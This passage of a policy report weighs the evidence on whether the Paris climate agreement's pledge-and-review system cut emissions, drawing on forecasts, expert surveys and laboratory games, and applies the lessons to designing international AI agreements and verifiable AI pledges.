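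| Change from 2015 to 2024 | Forecast from earlier trends | Implied by the first pledges | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +5.3% | −7% | +5.6% |
| Carbon intensity | −20% | −31% | −25% |

Emissions were almost exactly at the level projected from earlier trends. Carbon intensity fell more than expected, but the world economy grew by 41 percent, which more than offset the gain.

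Carbon intensity fell by 3.1 percent a year in this period, about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than forecast from pre-Paris data. The forecast was a 20 percent fall over nine years, or about 2.4 percent a year. Comparing the actual fall with the 1960 to 2015 average of 1.1 percent a year therefore exaggerates the change.

These figures give a rough estimate of the largest effect one could credit to Paris. With the same economic growth and the forecast fall in carbon intensity, emissions in 2024 would have been 1.41 × 0.80 = 1.13 times their 2015 level. Actual emissions were 1.41 × 0.75 = 1.06 times the 2015 level, about 6 percent lower than with the forecast fall. This calculation counts everything the forecast missed as an effect of Paris, including any unexpected drop in the price of solar power. The forecast's 90 percent range for the fall in carbon intensity was 8 to 27 percent,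 so the actual fall of 25 percent is within ordinary variation. Raftery accordingly writes in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* that the team can't be sure Paris caused the improvement, only that the data are "consistent with it".

Some countries beat their forecasts by more. German emissions fell by 28 percent, compared with a forecast of 2 percent and a pledge that implied 9 percent. US emissions fell by 10 percent, though they were forecast to rise by 2 percent, and Jiang and colleagues think this suggests that measures taken in response to Paris had an effect. But the United States left the agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, so something other than the agreement probably explains a good part of the fall. China cut its carbon intensity by 37 percent, slightly more than its pledge implied, but its emissions still rose by 18 percent.

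This method needs decades of comparable data from before the agreement. Nobody has such a record of how AI companies test their models or act on the results, so researchers can only tell whether an AI pledge changed these practices if they start measuring them before the pledge takes effect.

### Comparisons between countries

Researchers often estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. They could do this for the Kyoto Protocol because only wealthy countries had targets. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so hardly any are left for comparison. *The Effect of the Paris Agreement on Carbon Emissions* (Paulin, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, uses as its control group the countries that the agreement did not yet cover at a given time. These countries make a poor control group because most governments had announced their pledges before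 the Paris conference and could act on them before they formally joined.

*Has the Paris Agreement Shaped Emission Trends?* (2025) covers 106 middle-income countries. Its statistical model of emissions, energy use, income and population includes a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 2015. The variable's estimated effect is slightly higher emissions, but this is far from statistically significant (t = 0.96, where about 2 is the usual threshold).

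This result is weak evidence against the Paris Agreement. The variable includes the effects of everything else that changed after 2015, and it switches on almost a year before delegates adopted the agreement. The same model implies that countries emit less in the long run when they use more energy, which is a reason to doubt its other results.

Another option is to study national policies, since an agreement can lower emissions only through what people do in response to it. BBVA Research's *Do Climate Policies Deliver?* (2025) uses an OECD database that covers up to 130 policy instruments in nearly 50 countries since 1990 and includes ratings of how strict they are. A record that long can show whether governments tightened their policies faster after 2015, but not whether Paris was the reason, because tightening caused by an election or a drop in technology costs would look the same in the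 data.

### What experts believe

In *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, the OECD asked people who work on climate policy to imagine what would have happened without the agreement, rather than calculating it. It received 70 responses from government experts in 64 countries and 178 from experts outside government. Average agreement was 76 to 79 percent that national emission targets are stronger because of Paris, and 68 to 76 percent that emissions themselves are lower.

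The respondents also rated how far they agreed that climate policies were strict in 2024, and that they would have been strict without the Paris Agreement. The average rating for actual policies was about 70 percent among government experts and 52 percent among the others. Without the agreement, it was only 32 to 41 percent. According to the OECD's *Overview and policy highlights*, respondents thought the agreement had mainly kept political attention from fading and had done less to raise ambition.

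Their answers imply that climate policy would have stalled or weakened after 2015 without the agreement, even though, according to the same survey, it got stronger between 2000 and 2015. This is possible, because a second failure after Copenhagen could have discouraged many governments. But the respondents were guessing about something nobody could observe, and many of them have spent years working on these policies. The survey is better evidence of the agreement's reputation among specialists than of its effect on emissions.

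Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked experts the narrower question of whether governments would keep their pledges. Each expert assessed their own country and many others, the team writes in *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* (Brookings). The experts judged that the countries with the boldest pledges were the most likely to keep them, and they rated Europe's credibility exceptionally high. Some theorists had expected bold pledges to be less credible.

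The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions were statistically unimportant. Since most of these institutions are much older than the Paris Agreement, countries with credible pledges may be the ones that would have acted anyway. Paris may also have led them to promise more than they otherwise would have, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

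The ratings are also dated, since the team completed the survey in 2020, under the first Trump administration. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that experts from North America were the most pessimistic about their own countries' pledges. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News, in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the poor US rating partly reflected the survey's timing.

### Pledges and reviews in the laboratory

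Researchers can create the counterfactual in a laboratory by giving some groups a review and others none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, did this with 195 students in groups of five.

Each student received some cash, five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. They could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Each of the five players received €0.05 for every chip contributed. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the chance of this loss by two percentage points, down to zero if the group contributed all 100.

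The cheap black chips stand for easy emission cuts, and a group has only 25 of them, so it can't avoid the disaster without using expensive red ones. Once the group has contributed more than 50 chips, a player who contributes a red chip gives up €1 and gets back €0.45, of which €0.05 is a direct return and €0.40 comes from the lower risk (2 percent of €20). The five players together gain five times as much, €2.25. The group therefore does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by leaving the contributions to the others.

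Players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a contribution, and then contributed in two rounds. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see them. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

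The reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Without a review, players proposed an average group target of 79 chips. When they knew that a review would follow the pledges or come at the end, they proposed about 13 chips more, and higher targets led to higher pledges. Contributions rose noticeably only when the review came at the end. Those groups contributed 19 percent more than groups without a review, which lowered the average risk of disaster from 84 to 62 percent.

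Even this result is uncertain, because there were only about ten groups in each version. If the review had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine (P = 0.112). A more lenient, one-sided test gives P = 0.086, which is also above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A review at the end comes too late to change anyone's contribution, so any effect must come from players knowing about it in advance. Barrett and Dannenberg find that the reviews worked indirectly. Higher targets led to higher pledges, which led players to expect more from one another, and players who expected more gave more. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave little too. One or two free riders were usually enough to spoil the result for the group, partly because the others cut their own contributions in the second round.

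Among players who contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades in the review at the end. If governments expect the same treatment, they have a reason to pledge less.

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got better results from a review with more power. Participants played in pairs. Each could contribute up to 12 units, and each then received three quarters of the combined total. In the versions with a review, pledges were carried out automatically, but only if both players approved them. If either player refused, neither contributed anything, and in the basic version both kept their 12 units.

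Contributions averaged 2.6 units without a review and 5.5 in the basic version with one. In two other versions, chance determined what each player received after a refusal, and contributions averaged only 3.5 and 3.3 units, which is not clearly more than without a review. Players in all three versions earned about 10 percent more than players without a review. Contributions in the basic version also stayed high over 20 rounds, whereas contributions without a review declined, as they usually do in such games.

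The veto protects generous players. Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other only 6. If both approve, the first ends up with 13.5 units and the second with 19.5. If the first player refuses, he loses only 1.5 units, while the other loses 7.5. Players can therefore pledge a lot safely, since they can still back out, but they risk a refusal if they pledge little. The result contradicts Harstad's bargaining model, which inspired the experiment and predicts that this kind of review helps only under uncertainty.

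Paris has neither a vote on pledges nor any way to carry them out automatically. Lippert and Tremewan, like Harstad, compare the experiment's vote to ratification, since a government could see everyone's pledges in 2015 before deciding whether to join. But governments that have already joined face no such decision when new pledges arrive every five years, so the experiment is better evidence for a stronger procedure than for the one governments adopted.

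*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the actual agreement. In groups of three, 371 participants chose how much to produce over 18 rounds. Producing more earned more money but also raised everyone's risk of losing the round's earnings. In some versions, participants pledged limits on their production, put them to a majority vote and then decided individually whether to join. Some versions added fines for breaking a pledge, ratings by other players, or both.

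None of this lowered production, which averaged 23.5 units without any agreement and between 23.2 and 24.0 units in the other versions. The best level for the group would have been 19.2. At least 90 percent of production decisions stayed within the pledged limits because the limits were so loose. Only 13 to 33 percent of pledges were below what the participant had produced before. Fines made participants somewhat more likely to comply but did not make their pledges more ambitious, since anyone could avoid a fine by pledging a high limit or staying out of the agreement.

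Countries also make pledges before they know what keeping them will cost. *Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026) added this uncertainty to a similar game and found that players pledged cautiously. A review raised their pledges. It also raised contributions in groups where everyone faced similar costs, but not in groups with differing costs, which are closer to the real world. Players graded one another mainly on how much they had contributed and tended to ignore how expensive contributing was for each player.

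### What students can and cannot show about states

These experiments isolate the effect of other participants' disapproval, which no study of real countries can do. Disapproval without a veto had little or no effect in them. Del Ponte and colleagues find a similar pattern in earlier research, where ratings by other players raised cooperation slightly or not at all, and any improvement tended to fade.

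Students in the experiments decide for themselves, in about an hour, with small sums at stake. A government has to deal with voters, courts, companies and its own ministries, and it will meet the same governments again for decades. If it breaks a pledge, the opposition can use that against it and an environmental group can take it to court. The experiments leave out this domestic pressure, so they can't rule out that Paris had an effect through it.

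Other simplifications probably make the laboratory results too optimistic. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, their players saw exactly what everyone had contributed and could compare pledges directly. Governments write their pledges in different units, and there are far more governments than the five players in each game, which usually makes free riding more tempting. Fuel prices also fall when some countries burn less oil and coal, so others may burn more. The percentages from these games therefore can't be applied to emissions.

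### Reviews in other areas of international politics

Governments have reviewed one another's conduct for decades in other fields. Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland, in *Understanding Pledge and Review*, looked at research on five such systems:

- the World Trade Organization's reviews of trade policy
- the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) consultations with its members on economic policy
- the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments assess each other's human rights record
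- the expert committees that monitor UN human rights treaties
- the International Labour Organization's (ILO) supervision of labor standards

Researchers studying five international review systems found 3,552 papers, kept the 78 relevant ones and recorded what seemed to help or hinder each system. Accurate information mattered in all five, and reviewers got more of it when they could draw on sources other than the government under review. Reviews by experts helped governments learn, while reviews by other governments put more political pressure on them. Reviews also worked better when they recurred and followed up on earlier recommendations. Publishing the results allowed campaigners to use them in their own countries, especially in human rights and labor.

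Many recommendations were too vague to act on, and most reviewers had too little time and money. The IMF was the exception, with a budget of about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $200 million for the UN climate secretariat.

Paris does fairly well on this list. It uses both experts and other governments as reviewers, repeats its reviews and publishes most of the results. Raiser and colleagues see its main weakness as the rule that reviewers are not allowed to judge whether a country's pledge or policies are adequate, which leaves them with little of substance to recommend. They conclude that reviews alone give governments few reasons to change policy significantly, and they see no reason to expect a major effect on emissions. Even the more successful reviews depended on other forces. Powerful governments back the IMF, alliances affect how much pressure the human rights reviews exert,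 and the ILO's reviews work best when diplomatic ties add to the pressure.

This comparison usefully complements the experiments because it covers real states, but it also has limits. Raiser and colleagues did not weight the 78 papers by quality, and they could not separate the effect of a review from the politics around it. None of the five systems has pledges that are supposed to grow over time. Their conclusion about Paris is a forecast, because they wrote before any country had submitted a biennial transparency report.

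### The dispute between defenders and critics

Many defenders of Paris argue that it changed expectations, which is the best case for the agreement and does not depend on its reviews. EnergyNow reports that Niklas Höhne, co-founder of NewClimate Institute, credits it with creating "a whole new idea of going to zero" emissions. Once nearly every government had accepted a common temperature goal, companies and officials had reason to expect stricter climate policy and to invest accordingly. Laurence Tubiana, one of the agreement's main architects, makes a similar argument in Harvey (2025), *Where Global Emissions Stand, 10 Years After The Paris Climate Agreement*, which reports that investment in clean energy is now twice that in fossil fuels and that about a fifth of new cars are electric.

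If Paris worked this way, the studies that found no effect could easily have missed it. Expectations would change in every country at about the same time, so comparing countries would not reveal the effect, and laboratory experiments would not capture it because the students in them have no investors to persuade. Defenders can also point to Jiang and colleagues' estimate that the chance of more than 3 °C of warming is now 9 percent, down from 26 percent with data up to 2015, because carbon intensity has fallen faster.

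Critics can reply that this argument is almost impossible to test, because its supporters can credit Paris with any good news about clean energy. Emissions in 2024 matched a forecast made from pre-Paris data. Solar power was getting cheaper long before 2015, and much of the fall in expected warming depends on starting from a high estimate. The experiments also suggest that governments might keep their pledges without changing course simply because they pledge what they already intend to do.

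The critics are right that nothing in the evidence supports crediting Paris with 1.4 °C, as the COP31 draft does. But they can't show that the effect was zero, and a modest effect seems more likely, because carbon intensity improved somewhat faster than expected and most of the experts surveyed believe the agreement kept climate policy going. Paris probably had a larger effect on targets than on emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg found this pattern among students, and the OECD's experts reported a weaker version of it for governments.

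Defenders and critics of the Paris Agreement disagree least about its reviews. Defenders mostly credit the common goal and the domestic politics it set off, and research on reviews gives critics little reason to think that reporting and grading alone would change much. An AI agreement that borrowed only the reporting and review procedure from Paris would be copying the part with the weakest evidence behind it.

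## Choosing between broad voluntary pledges and a narrower binding deal for AI

Anyone designing an international AI agreement first has to decide whether governments should set their own commitments or negotiate common limits that bind everyone who signs, as they did in Kyoto. Fewer governments would probably sign a binding deal. A model by the economist Bård Harstad shows when each approach achieves more. Applied to AI, it implies that a binding deal would achieve more, because so few countries can build frontier models. But the two that matter most, the United States and China, have shown little interest in binding themselves.

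### Harstad's model

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, imagines identical countries that can each contribute to something that benefits all of them, such as a stable climate. A contribution here means effort beyond what a country would make for its own sake. Each unit helps every other country equally, while the cost to the contributor rises faster and faster. With the simplest numbers:

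payoff = what the other countries contribute − ½ × (own contribution)²

A contribution of 2 units therefore costs a country 2, and a contribution of 4 costs it 8.

Countries first decide whether to join. The members then settle how much each will contribute, and outsiders contribute nothing. The result depends on the weight, w, that each member gives to the others' interests. In hard bargaining over common targets, countries trade concessions until each counts a benefit to another member as fully as its own, so w = 1. When countries write their own pledges, w is lower. It stays above zero because a country that pledges a little more reduces the risk that the others will reject the agreement or fail to ratify it. Each member then contributes:

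contribution = w × (members − 1)

If self-set pledges lower w to 0.25, three countries would contribute 0.5 units each, or 1.5 in total, compared with 2 each, or 6 in total, under a strict deal. Many economists dislike pledge and review for this reason. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) quotes Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, who called it "completely inadequate".

But a strict deal can't keep more than three members. If a fourth joins, each country contributes 3 units and receives 9, for a payoff of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. A country that leaves contributes nothing and still receives 2 units from each of the other three, for a payoff of 6. With three members, staying and leaving both give a payoff of 2, so nobody gains by leaving. In general, an agreement can keep up to 1 + 2/w members, which is three when w = 1 and nine when w = 0.25.

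Nine countries with self-set pledges contribute 0.25 × 8 = 2 units each, which is the same per country as in the strict deal and three times as much in total. The advantage disappears if there aren't enough countries to attract, or if many would join a strict deal anyway. Harstad calls countries that would join anyway "committed" and gives the example of EU members, which can't easily opt out of a treaty that the rest of the EU joins.

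| Situation | Total under a strict deal | Total under self-set pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Many possible members, none committed | 3 × 2 = 6 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Only four possible members | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Many possible members, seven committed | 7 × 6 = 42 | 9 × 2 = 18 |

With five or six committed members, the strict deal would already produce more in total (20 or 30 units), but those members would be better off with pledges because they would carry most of the cost themselves.

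Harstad uses the model to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, emerging economies became large enough emitters that an agreement needed them, and seven countries that had signed Kyoto declined to join its second round. There were more countries to attract and fewer committed ones, and both changes favor pledges in the model. Modest pledges are also easier to keep. If countries punish a cheater by ending all cooperation, the strict deal holds only if governments value the next period's payoff at least half as much as today's. For pledges with w = 0.25, they need to value it only one eighth as much.

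The model fits this history partly because Harstad built it to, and he acknowledges that Kyoto and Paris are only two data points. The limit of three members also comes from the model's particular formulas. If a country expects others to leave the agreement if it does, it has more reason to stay, and larger strict deals can survive.

### How the incentives differ for AI

Frontier AI looks like the case with few possible members. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the United States as the leader and China as about seven months behind. If only these two mattered, a strict deal would do better than self-set pledges in Harstad's model. Each country would contribute 1 unit for a net gain of 0.5, and neither would want to leave, because the deal would end if either did. With self-set pledges, each would contribute only 0.25, with no other members to make up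 the difference.

However, the model leaves out rivalry, since its countries care about what the others contribute but not about who is ahead. In *What AI Governance Demands* (2026, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*), former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio writes that the United States and China each believe falling behind would leave them vulnerable. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that both may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate, and reports a widespread American fear that more regulation would help Chinese firms.

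Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) describes a free-rider problem for emissions that also applies to AI. If a government restricts its AI companies, countries without frontier companies benefit while giving up almost nothing. That government also risks strengthening a rival, which is rarely a serious worry when a country closes a coal plant. But an accident with a powerful model could do great damage in the country that built it, so governments have a selfish reason to be careful even without an agreement.

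Moving first is also riskier in AI than in climate policy. Countries that bought solar panels early paid high prices, but their demand helped make panels cheaper for everyone else. Pausing the training of a new AI model doesn't make anything cheaper for other countries, and the US could lose its lead if it paused for more than seven months while China kept going. Testing and security are more like solar power, because other countries can copy methods that the first one paid to develop.

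The damage a single defector can do depends on what the others have promised. If a country with a tenth of global emissions refuses to cut while the others halve theirs, global emissions still fall by 45 percent. But if the danger comes from any model above a certain level of capability, a holdout that is seven months behind can build one seven months later. The others gain only time, which may still be valuable if they use it to prepare. Finke describes a country outside the agreement that starts well behind but obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the members might have little warning. A defector does less to undermine promises to secure models against theft, because each company that keeps its promise removes a target even if another company does nothing.

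Rivalry also gives the two leaders a reason to prefer a mutual limit to separate pledges. If both hold back equally, neither falls behind, whereas a government that sets its own pledge cannot be sure its rival will match it. But rivalry also increases the reward for cheating, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a coal plant.

### The case for a Paris-style agreement

Palacio proposes an "AI Paris Agreement" that would borrow the climate treaty's broad participation and regular updates. She thinks an AI framework would lack legitimacy if it looked like a Western alliance against China, so it should give middle powers and developing countries a voice. She takes from nuclear arms control the lesson that countries need testing, limits and verification when they don't trust one another.

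Her plan therefore goes well beyond Paris. It includes common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, protection of model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and independent testing of the riskiest systems. Unlike Paris, it would let political bodies impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. But Harstad's model suggests that some governments would stay out of Palacio's stricter version unless staying out also had consequences.

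*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more cautious, warning that governments may avoid criticizing others for missing their pledges for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. It says a broad agreement would still be valuable as a sign that rivals can cooperate, and notes that the United States and China have worked together on UN resolutions about AI.

Even voluntary commitments don't guarantee participation. InnovationAus' *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* reports that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the 2025 Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration. According to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the United States was open to voluntary coordination by the New Delhi summit a year later. A global forum also has to satisfy its most reluctant members. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could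 reduce any AI deal to the lowest common denominator.

### The case for Montreal's trade measures

Josephine Schwab, who works on AI governance, draws mostly warnings from climate policy. In a comment on *What AI governance can learn from climate*, she argues that Paris failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, whereas the Montreal Protocol included trade measures against countries that stayed out. She wants AI treaties to use market access or legal liability in the same way. She also attributes Montreal's success to specific, measurable indicators from scientists, and suggests binding capability thresholds that models must not cross without further safeguards.

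Under the Montreal Protocol, members may not trade chlorofluorocarbons, a group of ozone-depleting chemicals, with non-members (Taipei Times, 2024). As more countries join, those that stay out lose access to a larger market. In Harstad's example, the fourth member of a strict deal leaves because it gains 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 by doing so. A trade penalty larger than 1.5 would keep it in. A strict deal with nine members would produce 72 units, four times as much as nine self-set pledges. But a member could gain 24 by leaving, so the penalty would have to be at least that large. Harstad concludes that market access may be one of the few incentives strong enough to make an agreement both broad and deep. He is skeptical of ordinary economic sanctions because they also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes them hard to sustain.

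Trade in advanced chips is the closest AI equivalent to the trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Under a similar proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) consider trade and sharing the benefits of AI the two most promising incentives. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement.

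These measures mainly pressure countries that depend on members for chips or customers. They would have much less effect on a leading country with its own suppliers and a large home market, which is the country a strict deal needs most. Exclusion also gives outsiders a reason to build their own chip industry, and the threat would weaken as they succeeded.

Montreal may also be a misleading precedent. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) recommends it as a model, but notes that it dealt with a limited group of chemicals, while fossil fuels provide 80 percent of the world's energy. Companies and armies use AI for so many purposes that a ban on AI itself would be closer to a ban on fossil fuels. Montreal is a better precedent for restricting only the most powerful chips or the largest training runs.

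### The case for a conditional safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international AI agreements, then proposed their own. Under their treaty, governments would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold would have to pass audits of the model, the company's information security and its risk management. Government AI safety institutes would test the model during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would need to join for it to be effective.

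Most AI development would fall below the threshold and continue as before, so governments would give up less by joining the treaty than by agreeing to a general halt. But this depends heavily on where they set the threshold. The proposals in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and lack a common unit of risk for choosing among them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for a much stricter treaty, meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. It assumes that major governments have already recognized the danger. Scholefield and colleagues likewise accept that their own treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, which may happen only after AI has caused serious harm.

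Finke compares AI to nuclear weapons. Governments accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at at least one in three. If governments came to fear AI as much, they might accept limits on their sovereignty that they now reject.

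A binding treaty would still be hard to enforce. Finke assumes that its members could not shut down one another's data centers, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The designers of the Paris Agreement relied on reputation too. A legal duty may make a breach more embarrassing, but it doesn't by itself add a penalty.

Other researchers think the obstacles to a treaty are too great for now. Negotiating and ratifying one takes years, and the United States, China and the EU regulate AI in different ways. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick and by Huw Roberts and colleagues to build on existing organizations, technical standards and non-binding agreements instead.

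### Small groups that experiment

Sabel and Victor (2016) argue in *Making the Paris Process More Effective* that governments often don't know what to promise on climate. Both Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges assume that they do. Negotiating one comprehensive deal works when the parties understand their own interests and know which measures will be effective, as the United States and the Soviet Union largely did when they limited nuclear arsenals. When uncertainty is high, cautious governments refuse to commit to anything they may not be able to deliver.

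Sabel and Victor propose "experimentalist governance". A group sets a provisional goal when it agrees that a problem is urgent but has not agreed how to solve it. Companies, local authorities or small groups of countries then try different solutions and must report the results. Reviewers compare them, drop what failed and spread what worked. The group then tightens, relaxes or extends the goal and repeats the process.

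This demands more than letting members do as they please. The group needs a central body to collect and compare results. It also needs a severe penalty, which Sabel and Victor call a "penalty default", for members who persistently refuse to share information or take part in good faith. Exclusion from a valuable market is one example. In 2016, they described the first Paris pledges as "a mess" because countries had no common format and little chance to learn from one another.

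Their main example is again the Montreal Protocol. They dispute that the ozone problem was easy, since nobody knew at first how quickly or cheaply industry could replace the chemicals. Technical committees examined the options, members adjusted their goals, and countries could get more time, within limits, when no substitute was available. On this account, Montreal worked because its members learned as they went, with trade measures as a backstop, so an agreement that copied only the trade measures would lack the learning process that Montreal also relied on.

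Critics doubt that the method can overcome political conflict. Battistoni asks in *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation* why three decades of experience with Montreal have done so little for the climate. Wallace-Wells says in Boston Review that Paris already lets countries experiment. Wallace-Wells also cites research by Matto Mildenberger and Michaël Aklin, who found that climate policy has stalled mainly because of domestic fights between winners and losers rather than free riding between countries. Sabel and Victor answer that interests can change as people discover what is possible, so solving problems is part of politics.

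For AI, this approach could start with safety institutes. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the British and American institutes have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small group of institutes could test the same model with different methods, compare which dangers each method missed and update a shared standard. But Sabel and Victor admit that their approach is slow, and AI companies may release several new models before the institutes finish a round.

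### The facts that would decide

The choice depends mostly on how many countries can build the most dangerous models. If the number stays at two or three, a broad agreement gains little from its other members, and Harstad's model favors a strict deal. If cheaper training or easier access to chips raises the number to dozens, a deal between the leading countries would cover too few of them, and the case for pledges or trade measures gets stronger.

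A strict deal also depends on whether the United States and China would each accept limits if the other did. Their reluctance to sign voluntary declarations doesn't show that they would refuse, because such declarations give neither country assurance that the other will limit itself. A better test is whether either government lets outsiders inspect a data center or a model in return for the same access. If neither does, a binding treaty without them would mostly restrict countries that are not at the frontier of AI development.

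How well trade measures work depends on how long an excluded country would need to replace the chips or customers it lost. The threat of exclusion could bring followers into an agreement if replacement would take many years, but if it would take only one or two, exclusion would mostly speed up the search for other suppliers.

Finally, a strict rule depends on reliable tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's safety institute has said current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Until they can, a treaty that fixes detailed tests could bind everyone to the wrong ones. This risk favors Sabel and Victor's revisable goals, although governments could still agree on simpler duties, such as securing models against theft.

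For now, these facts favor a binding agreement among a small group of countries that includes the United States and China, with a few firm duties and testing rules that the group can revise. Until both countries are willing to join, pledges that each country sets for itself are the more realistic option for reporting and testing, but they are a poor way to limit what the leading companies build.

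## Writing AI pledges that can be checked

Governments and companies that set their own AI pledges have to word them so that an outsider can later tell whether they kept them. That takes six elements:

- **Party:** who has to act
- **Quantity:** what will change, and by how much
- **Baseline:** the starting point for measuring the change
- **Scope:** what counts and what doesn't
- **Deadline:** when the result is due
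- **Conditions:** what would release the party from its promise, if anything

A climate pledge with all six might read: "Country A will cut its greenhouse gas emissions, excluding those from land use, to 40 percent below their 2020 level by 2035, whatever other countries do." Without the base year, the government could later measure from whichever year had the highest emissions. Without the exclusion, it could count a year with few forest fires as a success of its policy.

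Simple promises need fewer elements. A promise to publish a document by a certain date needs no baseline. A promise never to do something doesn't need one either, but it does need an especially clear definition of what is forbidden.

### How climate pledges leave room for evasion

A government can choose a climate target that it can meet even if its emissions rise. Under an intensity target, it promises to emit less per unit of economic output, so the limit on emissions grows with the economy. If a country's carbon intensity falls by 30 percent while its economy grows by 60 percent, its emissions rise by 12 percent (0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12). China's first Paris pledge included such a target, and the country's emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. Anyone could check this pledge, but they could not know in 2015 how many tonnes of emissions it would allow.

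The baseline can also be a forecast. Some governments promise to stay below "business as usual". ICAT, an initiative that helps countries report on climate action, defines this as projected emissions with no change in current policies. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes a year, forecasts 150 for 2035 and pledges to stay 20 percent below that. It may then emit 120 tonnes in 2035. If its officials assume faster growth and forecast 180, the same pledge allows 144. If the economy slows and emissions reach only 115, the country keeps its pledge without doing anything. A government that can revise its forecast later has even more room, so the accounting guide from the Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement (2022) includes a step for countries to clarify whether they will update the baseline.

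More than half of the Paris parties have made pledges that depend partly on outside support, and these are hard to check when the conditions are vague. Suppose a country promises to cut emissions by 10 percent on its own and by 30 percent with "adequate support". If it receives some money and cuts 12 percent, its government and the donors can blame each other for the shortfall. Nobody can settle the argument unless the pledge states how much money the country needed, in what form and by when.

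AI companies use similar conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released. A company with such a rule can lower its standards whenever a rival does, and if all companies have one, their standards can fall together without any of them breaking a promise.

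### What governments must disclose about their climate pledges

The parties to the Paris Agreement dealt with part of this problem at Katowice in 2018. UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018) lists the information that must accompany every pledge from the second round onwards, as far as it applies:

- the base year or other starting point, with the value of the indicator in that year and the source of the data
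- the target as a number relative to that starting point
- the circumstances in which the government may change the reference values
- start and end dates, and whether the target covers one year or several
- the sectors and gases covered
- the assumptions and methods behind the figures
- why the government considers its pledge fair and ambitious, and how it contributes to the treaty's goal

This covers most of the six elements but has no separate entry for conditions such as foreign finance. The rules also leave the kind of target to each government and govern only how it describes that target. A country that pledges policies rather than a number can supply "other relevant information" instead.

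A second set of rules covers accounting. Governments must keep their definitions, data sources and methods consistent from the pledge to the final report, and disclose any changes. They should try not to overestimate or underestimate projected emissions. Once they include a source of emissions, they should keep including it, and they must explain any omissions. These rules would transfer well to AI. For example, a company that counts its internally used models in one report should not drop them from the next because the results are embarrassing.

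Negotiators could not agree in 2018 on whether pledges should also share common "features", and postponed the question until 2024. In 2024 they postponed it again, to COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. Chatterjee (2026) describes the dispute in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted future pledges to be quantifiable and comparable, as did the small island states and the least developed countries. China, India, Egypt and the African and Arab groups saw no need for new rules.

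China, speaking for a group of like-minded developing countries, said that pledges were not meant to be added up and that comparing them would be "intrusive". The group also objected to treating pledges as only about emissions, since many also cover adaptation and finance. It opposed common features that ignored the difference between rich and poor countries. Egypt argued that a country could adopt the most complicated features and "still have no ambition".

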